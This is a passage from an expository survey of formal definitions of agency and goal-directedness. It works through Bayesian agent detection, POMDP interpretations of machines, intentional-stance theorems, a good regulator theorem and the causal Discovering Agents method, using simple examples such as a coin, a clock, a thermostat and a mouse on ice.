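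Applying the method to three of the test systems for 100 steps shows that even the preference for "device" depends on the details. The devices react to the current input and their own last output, which gives four situations. The two goals are matching the input and not matching it. The figures are for a typical run, in which each situation occurs 25 times.

| System | Devices | Goal-seekers | Probability of being an agent |
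|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 74.9 | 71.4 | 0.97 |
| Clock | 13.0 | 71.4 | Almost 0 |
| Copier | 13.0 | 4.6 | 0.9998 |

The coin now has a 0.97 probability of being an agent. A goal-seeker that makes a mistake half the time behaves exactly like a coin, and the goal-seeker has only one adjustable number, its error rate. The devices have four, one for each situation, so they spread their probability over more kinds of behaviour, including ones the coin doesn't show. If we include a plain coin-tosser among the devices and give it half of their weight, the coin's probability of being an agent falls to 0.20, even though its behaviour is the same.

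Under this method, the copier counts as an agent even though it never acts in Biehl's sense. The inverter gets the same probability because the list of goals also includes not matching the input. Bayes' rule identifies one goal that explains each device well, but it doesn't supply the list of goals.

Prior assumptions enter in two other places. One is the equal starting probability of "agent" and "device". If we assumed beforehand that only one object in a thousand was an agent, the object that went straight to the magenta balloon would have a little under a one-half probability of being an agent. The other clear verdicts would hardly change, because the evidence for them is much stronger.

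The other is the weight of each description, which matters more when the sets are large. Orseau and colleagues consider including every device that a computer program can describe. Under a scheme that goes back to the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, a program *ℓ* bits long gets a weight of 2^−*ℓ*, so each extra bit halves the weight. This set would include short programs for noise, so it would handle the coin. But it would also include programs that take a goal and work out the best actions. Any agent could then be redescribed as a device by adding a planning program of fixed length, so the goal-seekers' advantage could not grow past a fixed limit, however long we watched.

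Orseau and colleagues also consider the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. This penalises redescribing an agent as a device, but it creates the opposite problem. The time goal-seekers spend planning isn't counted, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest penalising goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal with a description of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^−2*ℓ* instead of 2^−*ℓ*. They don't derive the factor of two from anything more basic.

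Nozick's objection applies here in a more exact form. Solomonoff's weights ignore computing time, so they suit a Martian with unlimited computing power, while the speed prior suits an observer whose computing power is limited. The two can watch the same behaviour and reach different verdicts. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the result a subjective probability, which depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge. Dennett can still insist that, once we specify the observer's computing power, which description predicts better is an objective fact. But his claim is then about the relation between a system and a kind of observer, which is close to what he wrote in 1971.

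## When beliefs and goals can be consistently attributed to a system

Nozick's Martians can predict anything without attributing goals to it. But they could still ask whether a system works as a rational agent would, with internal states that change as beliefs should and outputs that are best given those beliefs.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that we know a system's physical dynamics, which they admit is a strong assumption, and check whether those dynamics are consistent with an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals. Consistency is enough, so the interpretation doesn't have to predict better than physics does.

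This is a real constraint because Bayes' rule determines what a rational agent should believe after receiving new evidence, given what it believed before. So if we attribute a belief to each state of a machine, its state changes must match the belief updates that Bayes' rule requires.

### Interpretation maps

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced the interpretation map, a function that assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine. A belief here is a set of probabilities for the possible hidden states of the outside world. The map is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's belief is the old state's belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule.

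One of their examples is a machine that receives the results of coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails, *d*. We can interpret it as working out which of two coins produces the tosses. Suppose one coin lands heads two times in three and the other one time in three, and *d* = 0 stands for even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them, so *d* stands for odds of 2^*d* to 1. A head moves the machine from *d* = 3, where the odds are 8 to 1, to *d* = 4, where they are 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

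The same machine fits other interpretations equally well. If one coin lands heads three times in four and the other one time in four, *d* stands for odds of 3^*d* to 1, and the updates are again correct. Nothing in the machine's dynamics favours one pair of coins over the other. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and leave open whether something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history, could determine which interpretation is right.

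Beliefs can also be consistent but false. Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on how the machine responds to its inputs, not on where the inputs come from. If we connected the machine to a fair coin, it would still update correctly, but on the false assumption that one of two biased coins produced the tosses. Allowing for false beliefs is an advantage, because an agent can reason well and still be wrong about the world, like someone who searches the house for keys that are at the office.

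Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states have the same belief, and some machines have no other. If an input can take a machine to either of two states, depending on chance, both states must have the belief that Bayes' rule gives for that input, so they have the same belief. If every state can follow every other on every input, all of them must have the same belief, and the machine can't learn anything.

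This result excludes pure noise, but it makes the approach fragile because the approach depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. A one-bit memory that always stores its last input can have beliefs about that input. If it had a one-in-a-billion chance of storing the wrong bit, every move would be possible and only the trivial interpretation would remain. Any real memory has some chance of error. A theory of approximately correct updating might avoid the problem, but Biehl and Virgo use exact updating for simplicity.

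### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs has no goals. To add them, Biehl and Virgo use a standard type of problem from artificial intelligence and control theory, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It describes a choice of actions by someone who can't see the state of the world directly, such as a doctor who must choose tests and treatments without knowing what illness a patient has. A POMDP has five parts:

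- the possible hidden states of the world, *h*;
- the possible actions, *a*;
- the possible sensor values, *s*;
- the probabilities *κ*(*h′*, *s* | *h*, *a*) of the next hidden state and sensor value, given the present hidden state and action;
- a reward, *r*(*h*, *a*), for taking each action in each hidden state.

The goal is to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Since the hidden state is unknown, the best action depends on how probable each hidden state is. A solution is therefore a rule, *π*\*, that gives the best action for each belief about the hidden state.

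Suppose a machine in state *m* produces an output *ω*(*m*), then receives an input *i* that takes it to a new state *m′*. Let *ψ*(*h* | *m*) be the probability of hidden state *h* under the belief we attribute to state *m*, and write *ψ*(*m*) for the whole belief. We can interpret the machine as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions.

1. Its beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Whenever input *i* can take the machine from *m* to *m′*,

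   *ψ*(*h′* | *m′*) = Σₕ *κ*(*h′*, *i* | *h*, *ω*(*m*)) *ψ*(*h* | *m*) / *P*(*i* | *m*).

2. Its outputs are the best ones for its beliefs:

   *ω*(*m*) = *π*\*(*ψ*(*m*)).

The numerator in the first condition is the probability, according to the old belief, that the world moves to *h′* and produces the input *i*. The denominator, *P*(*i* | *m*), is the total probability of receiving that input, which we get by adding the numerators for every *h′*. If the old belief gives an input a probability of zero, the condition doesn't apply, and the machine may respond to that input in any way.

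These conditions make precise Biehl's idea that goals connect perceptions with actions. Inputs change beliefs, and beliefs determine outputs, in a way that serves the goal. But the machine never receives the rewards, and both the rewards and the hidden states are parts of the interpretation that do not have to exist physically.

### Sondik's example

Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a solved problem in Sondik (1978), *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. The problem has two hidden states, two outputs and two inputs.

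| | Hidden state 1 | Hidden state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of output 1 in this state | 4 | −4 |
| Cost of output 2 in this state | 0 | −3 |
| Chance of moving from this state to state 1 after output 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of moving from this state to state 1 after output 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of input 1 if output 1 led to this state | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chance of input 1 if output 2 led to this state | 0.9 | 0.4 |

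Biehl and Virgo label the first two rows as rewards, but their solution is correct only if the numbers are costs, as in Sondik's problem. The goal is therefore to minimize the total cost, and a negative cost is a gain.

The machine stores one number between 0 and 1, *m*, which we interpret as the probability that the world is in hidden state 1. It produces output 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. Suppose that it starts at *m* = 0.5, so that it produces output 2. According to its belief, the chance that the world moves to state 1 is then 0.45. If it now receives input 2, which has a chance of 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, Bayes' rule gives

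*m′* = (0.45 × 0.1) / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12.

The table continues this run.

| Step | Belief in state 1 | Output | Next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.105 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.227 | 2 | |

The machine responds differently to the same input at different times. After the first input 2, its belief is still just above the threshold of 0.1188, so the machine repeats output 2. The second input 2 brings the belief below the threshold, and the output changes.

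The threshold also depends on future costs. If only the next cost mattered, output 1 would be better whenever *m* was below 0.2. When *m* is between 0.1188 and 0.2, output 1 gives a lower immediate cost, but output 2 is better in the long run, partly because it makes state 2, where costs are lower, more likely at the next step.

The machine's own rules are only arithmetic. For example, if *m* is at least 0.1188 and the input is 1, the machine replaces *m* with 9/5 − 72/(5*m* + 60). We can attribute these beliefs and this goal to the machine only when we pair it with Sondik's problem. Biehl and Virgo therefore propose using "agent" for the system together with the decision problem, not for the system alone. They present this as one example of a definition, and don't argue that all agents are rational or have beliefs.

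### The coin and the clock

The two conditions exclude the coin. If we take the side that is showing as the coin's state, either side can come up next from either state, whatever the input, so we must assign both states the same belief. The rule *π*\* gives one best action for each belief, but the coin outputs 0 in one state and 1 in the other, so it can't be following such a rule.

This depends, however, on whether we allow several actions to be equally good. Someone who has no preference between two actions may choose by tossing a coin, and nobody would call that irrational. If we allowed such ties, we could interpret the coin itself as an agent that doesn't care which output it produces.

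The clock meets both conditions without any such change. One example is a world whose hidden state alternates between 0 and 1, with a reward whenever the output equals that state. We can interpret the clock's phase as a correct and certain belief about the hidden state, and its output is always the best one. The clock's input has no effect on this belief, which is consistent with Bayes' rule because irrelevant evidence doesn't have to change a belief. So the conditions connect perceptions with actions through beliefs, but they don't require the perceptions to affect either.

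### Goals without internal states

A more general result shows that the clock is not a special case. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ignore internal states and consider only a system's policy, which gives the probability of each response to every possible sequence of inputs. They imagine a theorist who knows this policy and asks whether the system behaves as though it were pursuing a goal.

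To answer this, they pair the policy with a teleo-environment, an imagined environment with a goal built in. A teleo-environment receives the system's outputs and supplies its inputs. At each step it also produces a signal that stands for "success" or "no success", which the system never receives. The goal is to make it as likely as possible that success occurs at least once. If *S*(*π*, *ε*) is the probability of this for policy *π* in teleo-environment *ε*, the policy is optimal when

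*S*(*π*, *ε*) ≥ *S*(*π′*, *ε*) for every other policy *π′*.

We can then consistently treat the system as believing it is in *ε* and wanting to succeed there. As in Biehl and Virgo's approach, the belief may be false, since *ε* doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings.

After the system has produced an output and received an input, the rest of its policy should still be optimal for some updated belief. McGregor and colleagues prove that it is. The update takes the output and input into account, but oddly, it also assumes that success has *not* yet occurred, even though the system has no information about this and success may have occurred.

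They explain why with an example. On the first step, a system either succeeds and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors can't distinguish X from Y. The system needs action A to succeed again in X, and action B to succeed in Y. Suppose the chance of entering X is 0.9. The system should choose B, even though ordinary Bayesian reasoning implies that it is probably in X, because a second success adds nothing and the next action therefore matters only in Y. If B always works in Y, choosing it raises the chance of at least one success from 0.9 to 1.

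Similarly, someone who goes back to check a front door they probably locked should bring the key. The key is useless if the door is already locked, but in that case the trip makes no difference.

McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating "value-laden", because what the system should believe depends partly on what it wants. They also show that we can avoid it by replacing any teleo-environment with one in which success occurs at most once and each policy keeps its original chance of success. Ordinary Bayesian updating then works. In the example, the system would keep its 0.9 belief in X, but B would still be the best action because no further success would be possible there. The same behaviour therefore fits two different accounts of what the system believes.

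### Only deterministic policies have a goal of their own

Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, because if the system can never succeed, all policies are equally good, including the coin's. As with Biehl and Virgo's conditions, we can exclude the coin only if we don't allow ties. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask which policies are *uniquely* optimal, meaning that every other policy does worse. If a system's policy is uniquely optimal, someone who knew the belief and the goal could work out exactly what the system would do.

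A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic.

One half of the proof shows that a random policy is never uniquely optimal. Any random policy is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs:

*S*(*απ*₁ + (1 − *α*)*π*₂, *ε*) = *αS*(*π*₁, *ε*) + (1 − *α*)*S*(*π*₂, *ε*).

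An average can't be higher than everything that goes into it, so at least one of the other policies does at least as well. Suppose output 0 leads to success with probability 0.7 and output 1 with probability 0.4. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a probability of 0.55, which is worse than always choosing 0. If both outputs had the same probability of success, tossing the coin would do as well as always choosing either one.

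The other half constructs a teleo-environment for any given deterministic policy. As long as the system follows the policy exactly, success has a probability of 3/4 at each step. After the first deviation, the system enters what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, where success never occurs. The inputs are random so that every possible input sequence can occur and the environment tests the whole policy.

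A system that follows the prescribed policy is certain to succeed eventually, since its chance of failing *n* times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before it succeeds, so only the prescribed policy succeeds with probability 1. For example, a system that follows the policy for two outputs and always deviates on the third has a 1 in 64 chance of never succeeding.

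This construction gives a clock that starts at 1 the goal of outputting 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, with any other output causing permanent failure. A stone that falls in a fixed way similarly has the goal of falling that way. The copier, the inverter, a switch with a known setting, and a pseudo-random number generator with a known starting value also have goals of this kind.

The theorem excludes the coin because it isn't deterministic, and Biehl hoped a definition of goal-directedness would exclude it. But the theorem excludes many other systems for the same reason, including the copier that gets one bit in ten wrong and a cat that stalks a pigeon and goes left or right around a tree at random. It therefore separates deterministic from random behaviour, which isn't the same as separating agents from mere processes.

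McGregor and colleagues describe the result as, in a sense, a "no-go theorem". Systems that are optimal for some goal don't behave in any special way, apart from being deterministic. So if all we require is that some goal fits the behaviour exactly, we can't distinguish agents from mere processes by their behaviour alone.

This is a serious challenge to tests like the one Orseau and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't refute them, because such tests can give contrived goals very little weight. To describe the goal "do exactly what this device does", we have to describe the whole device, so attributing the goal can't shorten our description.

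### Which attributions are worth making

McGregor and colleagues give much the same reply. They concede that their framework leaves out an important part of Dennett's view, that attributing beliefs and goals is far more productive for some systems than for others. The framework identifies consistent attributions but doesn't rank them. McGregor and colleagues suspect it would rarely be fruitful to explain a real agent's behaviour by a belief that it must act exactly as it does or fail.

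They suggest that the answer may lie in the cognitive limits of real agents, although they have only begun to work this out. They compare a system only with policies that share its limits, such as a small memory. Some of the results above then no longer hold. For instance, the value-laden update can fail because a system may not have enough memory to change its behaviour after only one particular history. The best policy for a system with very little memory can even be random.

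But limiting the policies we compare doesn't remove the contrived goals. A policy that does better than all others also does better than any smaller group of them. If a clock is uniquely optimal for the goal of ticking exactly as it does, it remains so when we compare it only with other simple devices. To exclude that goal, we would also have to limit the goals and beliefs we are willing to attribute.

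Limited cognition raises another difficulty. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues can't represent this difference, because both beliefs describe the same state of the world. They think that an account of the delays and errors in an agent's behaviour may need to represent it, which would require much more mathematics.

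### Regulators, doorstops and detectives

Another approach is to start with a system that does its job and ask what beliefs we can attribute to it. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Their theorem showed this only for some good regulators, and researchers in artificial life have since built many devices that do their tasks with no apparent model.

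In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the theorem that covers all good regulators, at least when everything is deterministic. They claim only that an observer can interpret a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, not that the regulator resembles what it regulates. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) had proved a related result in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, but it required a controller that could fully observe its environment, which few real agents can do.

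Each belief in the new theorem is a set of states that the environment might be in, which is simpler than a probability distribution. A thermostat shows how these beliefs work. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature and switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below, switches it off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. We want the room to stay between 19 and 21 degrees.

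If the heater is on at 19 degrees, the room warms to 20 and then 21, the heater switches off, and the room cools to 20 and then 19, where the cycle starts again. The thermostat and the room therefore stay within four combinations: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. Virgo and colleagues call a set like this a regulating set, *R*. Once the combined system is in *R*, it never leaves, and every combination in *R* is acceptable. The good set, *G*, contains all the acceptable combinations. If *x* is the state of the thermostat and *y* the temperature, the beliefs and norms that we attribute to the thermostat are

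- belief: *ψ*(*x*) = all *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *R*;
- norm: *φ*(*x*) = all *y* for which (*x*, *y*) is in *G*.

The "on" state thus stands for the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and the "off" state for the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs update consistently. If the heater is on, the room must next be at 20 or 21 degrees. If the thermostat then reads 21, it moves to the "off" state, whose belief includes 21. If it reads 20, it stays in the "on" state, whose belief includes both 19 and 20. This loses the information that the room isn't at 19, which the definition allows, but the belief still includes the true temperature.

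By the theorem, a system is a good regulator for given sets *G* and *R* exactly when these beliefs update consistently, at least one state has a non-contradictory belief, and every belief lies within the norm, so that *ψ*(*x*) ⊆ *φ*(*x*). A regulator therefore succeeds by the observer's standard exactly when it succeeds as judged by the beliefs attributed to it. The proof is short because the beliefs and norms are just *R* and *G* described separately for each state of the system. For the same reason, the theorem is not evidence that a regulator contains anything we would independently recognise as a model.

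It does distinguish a good thermostat from a bad one. If someone wires the heater to cool the room, the temperature leaves the range from any starting point, so there is no regulating set. But this result depends on the range we chose, since any device would be a good regulator if we accepted every temperature.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop can hold a door open, so we can attribute to it a belief about the door and a norm that the door satisfies. Its belief never changes, because it has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. The other extreme is a detective who examines clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. The beliefs we attribute to the detective change with each discovery, and we would expect them to reflect what the detective really knows. Most systems of interest lie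 in between, but Virgo and colleagues don't offer a measure of how trivial an interpretation is.

Such a measure would have to check more than whether the beliefs change. Suppose a lamp near the clock also alternates, and we want the two to stay in step. If they start in step, we can attribute to the clock a belief about the lamp that changes with every tick and is always correct. Yet the clock would tick the same way if someone unplugged the lamp. To exclude both the clock and the doorstop, we would have to require that the beliefs change *in response to* the inputs, as the thermostat's and the detective's do.

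Even then, the observer must still choose where the system's boundary lies, what it is trying to do, and which regulating set explains its success. Virgo and colleagues doubt that any of these is an inherent property of the system, though they suggest some ways to reduce the observer's role. One could study every possible boundary and goal at once, score the choices numerically, or look for biological reasons to prefer some goals, for example by letting the good set contain all the states in which the system still exists. This definition of the good set would give an organism a goal without an observer choosing it, but it would give a homing torpedo the wrong goal, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure of viability does.

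## Discovering Agents: would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

We can change what a system's outputs lead to and see whether its behaviour changes, instead of choosing a goal for it and checking whether its behaviour fits. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

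On this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though nothing could block the pipe better, because the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues start from Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's outputs, and they describe their definition as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it. Orseau and colleagues had compared how well "agent" and "device" explain a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a single choice between two options already has a very short description, so attributing a goal can't make it shorter. They also object that the comparison covers only what a system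 actually does, so it may count something like the rock as an agent.

### Causal graphs and their mechanisms

A causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. We find the arrows by intervening, which means setting a variable from outside instead of just observing it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, use the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler to make his grass green. Their causal graph has two object-level variables, the sprinkler and how green the grass is, with an arrow from the first to the second. Each also has a mechanism variable, which describes how it responds to its causes. The grass's mechanism is how green the grass becomes for a given amount of water, and the sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy. If we replaced the grass with a type that needs less water, Mr Jones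 would probably water it less, so there is also an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy.

Researchers who study causation often assume that mechanisms don't influence each other. For example, the air gets colder with altitude according to the same physical law in a flat country as in a mountainous one. The assumption is reasonable for mere processes, but it fails for Mr Jones, whose policy depends on how the grass responds to water. Kenton and colleagues look for such exceptions.

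Kenton's group adapted their graphs from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which divides mechanism variables into decision rules and other parameters. That division requires already knowing which variables are decisions. Kenton's group removed the labels that mark decisions and tried to recover them from experiments.

### The mouse on the ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Some cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise.

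Three object-level variables describe what happens: the direction the mouse chooses, its new position, and whether it gets the cheese. The direction influences the position, which influences whether the mouse gets the cheese. The three mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice (given by *p*), and where the cheese tends to be (given by *q*).

If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese by reaching the right-hand square when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is therefore

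*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If it goes left, its chance is 1 minus this number. The table shows what happens when we change *p*, *q* or both.

| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

The mouse can only respond to a change it can find out about. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine putting it in the same situation repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier rounds. To intervene on a mechanism, we change *p* or *q* in every round and wait for the mouse's behaviour to settle. To intervene on an object-level variable, we change it in only one round, after the mouse has finished learning. For instance, if we put the mouse on the left in that round, it has no chance to adapt its policy.

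To decide whether to draw an arrow from one variable to another, we change the first and see whether the second responds while all the others are held fixed. The mouse's policy responds when we move the cheese and when we change the ice, so we draw an arrow to the policy from each of their mechanisms. These arrows only reflect what the mouse learned in earlier rounds, though they seem to run backwards, from the consequences of a choice to the choice itself.

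The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake, while its position matters only as a way of getting the cheese. To capture this difference, the method marks some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. An arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if:

1. *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s mechanism when *W* no longer influences any other object-level variable;
2. *V*'s mechanism stops responding to *W*'s mechanism when *V* no longer influences any other object-level variable.

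The arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the policy is terminal. It meets the first condition because getting the cheese doesn't influence anything else in the graph. To check the second, suppose a machine carries the mouse to the right in three rounds out of four, whichever way it tries to go. Moving the cheese then gives the mouse no reason to change its policy.

The arrow from the ice's mechanism is not terminal. If the mouse gets the cheese in half the rounds wherever it ends up, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so the first condition fails.

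A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow starts from its mechanism. A utility is something an agent pursues for its own sake. All other variables are chance variables. So the mouse's direction is a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable.

This is an advantage over methods that need a list of possible goals in advance. We have to include the cheese in the model, but we don't have to say that the mouse wants it.

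### Three algorithms and five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues turn this procedure into two algorithms and add a third that works in the opposite direction. In the table, a game graph is a causal graph that labels the decisions and utilities and shows which agent each belongs to.

| Algorithm | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanised causal graph discovery | The results of interventions on all the variables | A causal graph with mechanisms and terminal arrows |
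| 2. Agency identification | The graph from algorithm 1 | A game graph |
| 3. Mechanism identification | A game graph | A causal graph with mechanisms and terminal arrows |

The second algorithm assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. The third draws an arrow to a decision's policy from every mechanism that could matter to someone choosing the best policy. If we apply the third algorithm to a game graph and then the second to the result, we get the original game graph. We may lose information if we apply them in the other order, because a game graph doesn't show every way mechanisms can influence each other.

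Kenton's group proves that the first two algorithms together give the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, and no two agents share a utility;
2. agents always choose the best policy, whatever the experimenter changes;
3. if several policies are equally good, an agent chooses between them in a fixed order;
4. only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal arrows;
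5. the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The paper gives examples where the first assumption fails. If a person and a helper robot share a utility, the second algorithm treats them as a single agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent that benefits from its choices only by changing what another agent does.

The fourth assumption is that only an agent's decision responds to its consequences in the required way, which is very close to the definition of an agent. The proof therefore shows that the algorithms find agents under this definition, but not that the definition is right. Under weaker assumptions, the method can still find decisions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

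The method can be used to correct models of existing or proposed systems. For example, critics worry that online recommendation systems may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. An earlier analysis, which Kenton's colleague Tom Everitt also worked on, suggested rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the game graph for this proposal, the user's later opinions don't influence the predicted clicks, so the system seemed to have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

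Considering the mechanisms can change the answer. If the developers built the user model from data on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would also change the model's predictions, and the system would learn a different policy. A path then runs from the mechanism of people's later opinions, through the mechanism of the predicted clicks, to the recommendation policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user. They note that the earlier analysis probably assumed a different way of predicting clicks, but the game graph alone can't show which.

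### Adapting a policy or adapting an action

The mouse doesn't see or smell the cheese before it moves, so it doesn't choose its direction in response to anything it perceives in that round. Another example in the paper is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses between options, like the arms of slot machines, and receives a reward each time. It also observes nothing in a round before choosing, but its earlier rewards influence its later choices.

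This differs from the adaptation of single actions, where what a system does depends on what it perceives at the time. The copier adapts its actions in that sense if the goal is to match its input, but its rule never changes. The bandit algorithm perceives nothing before it chooses, but its policy changes in response to the results of its choices.

A system that perceived nothing could not adapt its policy by itself, because it could not find out that its actions had different effects. In Biehl's sense of perception, the algorithm perceives a reward that changes its later choices. The definition therefore requires a system to perceive the consequences of its earlier actions, unless someone or something else adjusts its policy for it. But it doesn't require the system to perceive its current situation. MacDermott and colleagues likewise list perception and adaptation as separate dimensions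 of agency.

Perceiving the present situation can also make some changes of policy unnecessary. If the mouse could see the cheese, "go towards the cheese" would be the best policy for every value of *q*, so moving the cheese would no longer give it a reason to change its policy. It would still need a different policy if the ice usually made it slip to the wrong side, because it would then do better by heading away from the cheese. So a system that perceives more may need to change its policy less often, and we may have to try more kinds of intervention before we find one that changes it.

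### Changing the reward

We can apply the test to the coin, clock, copier, switch and learner by rewarding each device for copying its input, waiting for its behaviour to settle, and then rewarding it for reversing its input instead.

| System | Rule when we reward copying | Rule when we reward reversing | Does the reward change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Random output | Random output | No |
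| Clock | Alternates | Alternates | No |
| Copier | Copies | Copies | No |
| Switch | Follows its hidden setting | Follows the same setting | No |
| Learner | Copies | Reverses | Yes |

Only the learner responds. The test excludes the coin, as Biehl wanted, but it also excludes the clock and the copier. The clock met the self-determination requirement and could be interpreted as a rational agent with correct beliefs, and the method of Orseau and colleagues classified the copier as an agent.

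The test also handles contrived goals well. A clock behaves as if its goal were to tick as it does, but it would keep the same rhythm even if we rewarded a different one, so the goal fits its behaviour without explaining it.

The learner's output counts as a decision only if the arrow from the reward's mechanism to the learner's rule is terminal. To check the second condition, we make the reward independent of the output. If the learner keeps its setting when both rules earn the same, raising or lowering the reward doesn't change its rule, so the arrow is terminal.

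A cruder device might change its rule every time it gets no reward. It would also find the rewarded rule. But if we made the reward independent of its output, it would keep its rule if we always rewarded it and keep changing it if we never did. Its rule would depend on the reward even though its output had no influence, so the arrow would not be terminal and the algorithm would not label the output as a decision. This is a harsh result, since the device usually does the same job as the learner. It follows from the assumption that agents choose perfectly, which simple organisms and machines often don't.

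The Discovering Agents criterion also conflicts with Biehl's definition of action, under which a system acts only if something else could have happened in the same surroundings. Suppose the learner's surroundings contain a complete record of past rewards. Once the learner has settled, these surroundings determine its rule, and together with the input they determine its next output, so it no longer acts in Biehl's sense. The same applies to a mouse that always chooses the best policy. The better a system adapts to its surroundings, the more they determine what it does. If an agent must meet both criteria, a perfect learner could therefore stop being an agent once it finishes learning.

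### What counts as a policy

In a comment on Kenton's forum summary of the paper (zac_kenton 2022, *Discovering Agents*), Ryan Carey objected that the method works only after someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. In a physical system, we would need to know what counts as a policy and whether the things that influence it represent the effects of the system's actions. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition did more to clarify how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it.

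Even the learner's policy can be defined in more than one way. If its policy is the rule that connects its present input with its output, the policy changes when we reward the other rule. But if its policy gives an output for every possible history of inputs and rewards, the policy stays the same and already includes the change from copying to reversing. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about any rule that turns inputs into outputs. We can call it adaptive because its output changes with its input, or fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input. They conclude that we first have to agree on which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

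Everitt replied to Carey that the paper's analysis of the bandit algorithm offers a natural way to divide the variables. The analysis starts with two successive rounds, with the choice and reward in each as the object-level variables. The second round's policy depends on what happened in the first. Leaving out the first round's choice and reward but keeping their influence gives a direct arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy. Merging each first-round mechanism with the same mechanism in the second round then gives a one-round graph in which the reward's mechanism influences the policy.

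This answer works well for situations that repeat in separate rounds, but someone has to decide what counts as a round. If each step of the learner is a round, its rule is a policy that changes between rounds. If its whole run is a single round and we reset the learner afterwards, nothing carries over, so its policy never adapts. For many organisms, it isn't obvious whether a round should be a single movement, a day or a lifetime.

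MacDermott, Fox and colleagues concede in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that the method in *Discovering Agents* requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand. They also note that it only separates agents from non-agents and doesn't measure how goal-directed a system is. MacDermott and Everitt worked on both papers.

### The choice of variables

The results also depend on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

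| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, correct reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
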